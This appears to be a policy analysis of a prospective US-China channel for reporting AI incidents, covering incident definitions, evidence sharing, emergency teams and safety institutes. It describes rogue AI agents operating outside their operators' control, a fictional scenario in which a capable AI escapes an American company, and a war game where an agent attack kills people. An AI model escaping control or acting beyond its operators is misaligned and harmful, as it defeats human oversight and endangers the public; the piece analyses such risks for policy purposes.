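The first gap is that "incident" has no agreed meaning. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether it would cover a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A narrow rule would probably be the easiest to agree on. Each side could report any agent it found running outside its operator's control and reaching computers in the other country, whatever the cause. This would leave out theft and ordinary espionage, which neither government wants to discuss on such a line.

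It is also unclear who would answer. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in an earlier round of AI talks, while the Chinese side included several technical ministries in supporting roles. According to the article, Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, whereas Washington treated them as specialised risk management. If American engineers called with a list of infected servers and reached a diplomat, they might lose a day while the diplomat looked for the right ministry. Each side would need an engineer on duty and someone with the authority to speak for the government.

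The governments must also hear about an incident before they can report it. If the victim of the Medicare breach had been a Chinese ministry, the White House might have learned of it from Beijing, since American law imposes no general duty to disclose such incidents.

The governments also haven't said whether they would share data, which could matter more than the call itself. The political scientist Christopher LaRoche wrote in November that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that agents in sensitive systems were not a deliberate attack, The Straits Times reported. A denial would do little, because a guilty government would deny it too. Suppose Washington thinks it 50% likely that China is behind the agents. If an innocent China would always deny it and a guilty one would do so 95% of the time, a denial would lower Washington's estimate only to about 49%.

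A disk copy from an infected Chinese server would be better evidence than an official statement. Suppose an innocent government would hand one over 60% of the time and a guilty one 20%. Receiving the copy would then lower Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing was guilty from 50% to 25%. These numbers are invented, and a skilled attacker could doctor the disk, but the example shows why a line that carries only official statements would do little to change minds. The disk would also be useful to engineers even if Washington remained suspicious.

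### Other ways to reach each other

Computer emergency teams can exchange lists of infected machines without involving political leaders. China's national team has helped block malicious domains after a Microsoft lawsuit. If leaders quarrelled, these contacts would probably continue for longer than calls between ministers, though the teams' superiors could still order them to stop.

A network of government AI safety institutes offers another route, but mostly to American allies. Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France and Kenya launched it in November 2024, and members have tested models together. Chatham House recommends expanding its role so it can send expert teams during a crisis, beginning with countries that already trust each other enough to share intelligence. Its paper on AI crises also suggests that the institutes become recognised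 technical authorities, because their agreements with leading developers give them access that other bodies lack.

These institutes could identify a model or find a weakness in an agent faster than a foreign ministry. But they would need new powers from their governments to order a company to hand over its logs or a data centre to switch off a server. China is not a member of the network, but it has a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The network and the association could agree on a common format for incident reports before an incident happens. This would commit neither side to much and would spare engineers from arguing about terms during a crisis.

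The same Chatham House paper warns that large multilateral meetings move too slowly for an emergency. It recommends using them to agree on shared language in advance and relying on back channels once a crisis begins. Singapore, which belongs to the network and has reasonable relations with both governments, could pass technical findings between them if they stopped talking directly. The American and Cuban governments similarly used Swiss diplomats to negotiate an agreement on hijacking.

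### Do repeated crises bring rivals together?

Ånestrand thinks that constant crises would eventually force cooperation. In his scenario, criminals and states release more and more rogue agents, and there are 1.7 million by mid-2027. An engineered pandemic follows that August. In October a far more capable AI escapes from an American company, and the United States and China respond by jointly building an AI strong enough to confront it. Each crisis keeps up the political pressure to coordinate, so the two countries cooperate more closely than in the original *AI 2027* story.

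This is a forecast written as fiction, so it shows that such a path is conceivable, not that it is likely. In the story's first months, American AIs help American allies and Chinese AIs help China's partners. Early in 2027, both governments release more agents to attack each other. The two governments cooperate closely only in late 2027, after more than a year of escalating harm and a pandemic.

Rivals can learn from repeated crises only if the first one doesn't end in a fight. The RAND players were choosing between war and partnership in the first week, when they knew least. A wrong accusation at that point could lead to military moves, retaliation and a refused phone call. Each government would then have a real injury to blame on the other, even if they later learned that the agents had escaped by accident.

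Governments might be slower to act than the players feared, since Washington waited a long time to respond to WannaCry and Trump has been mild about Chinese hacking. But the attack in the game, unlike WannaCry, killed 26 people in Los Angeles in one day, and officials who expected more attacks would have much less patience. They would also easily find misleading clues. Copies of the model would probably be running on rented servers in China, and the model might be Chinese even if a criminal elsewhere had released it.

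Small accidents could help the two governments more than a catastrophe would. An escape that did little damage, such as the Tencent agents' search of a map app, would let officials call each other, compare logs and find that the other side was telling the truth. Neither government is known to have used the new channel for such a case.
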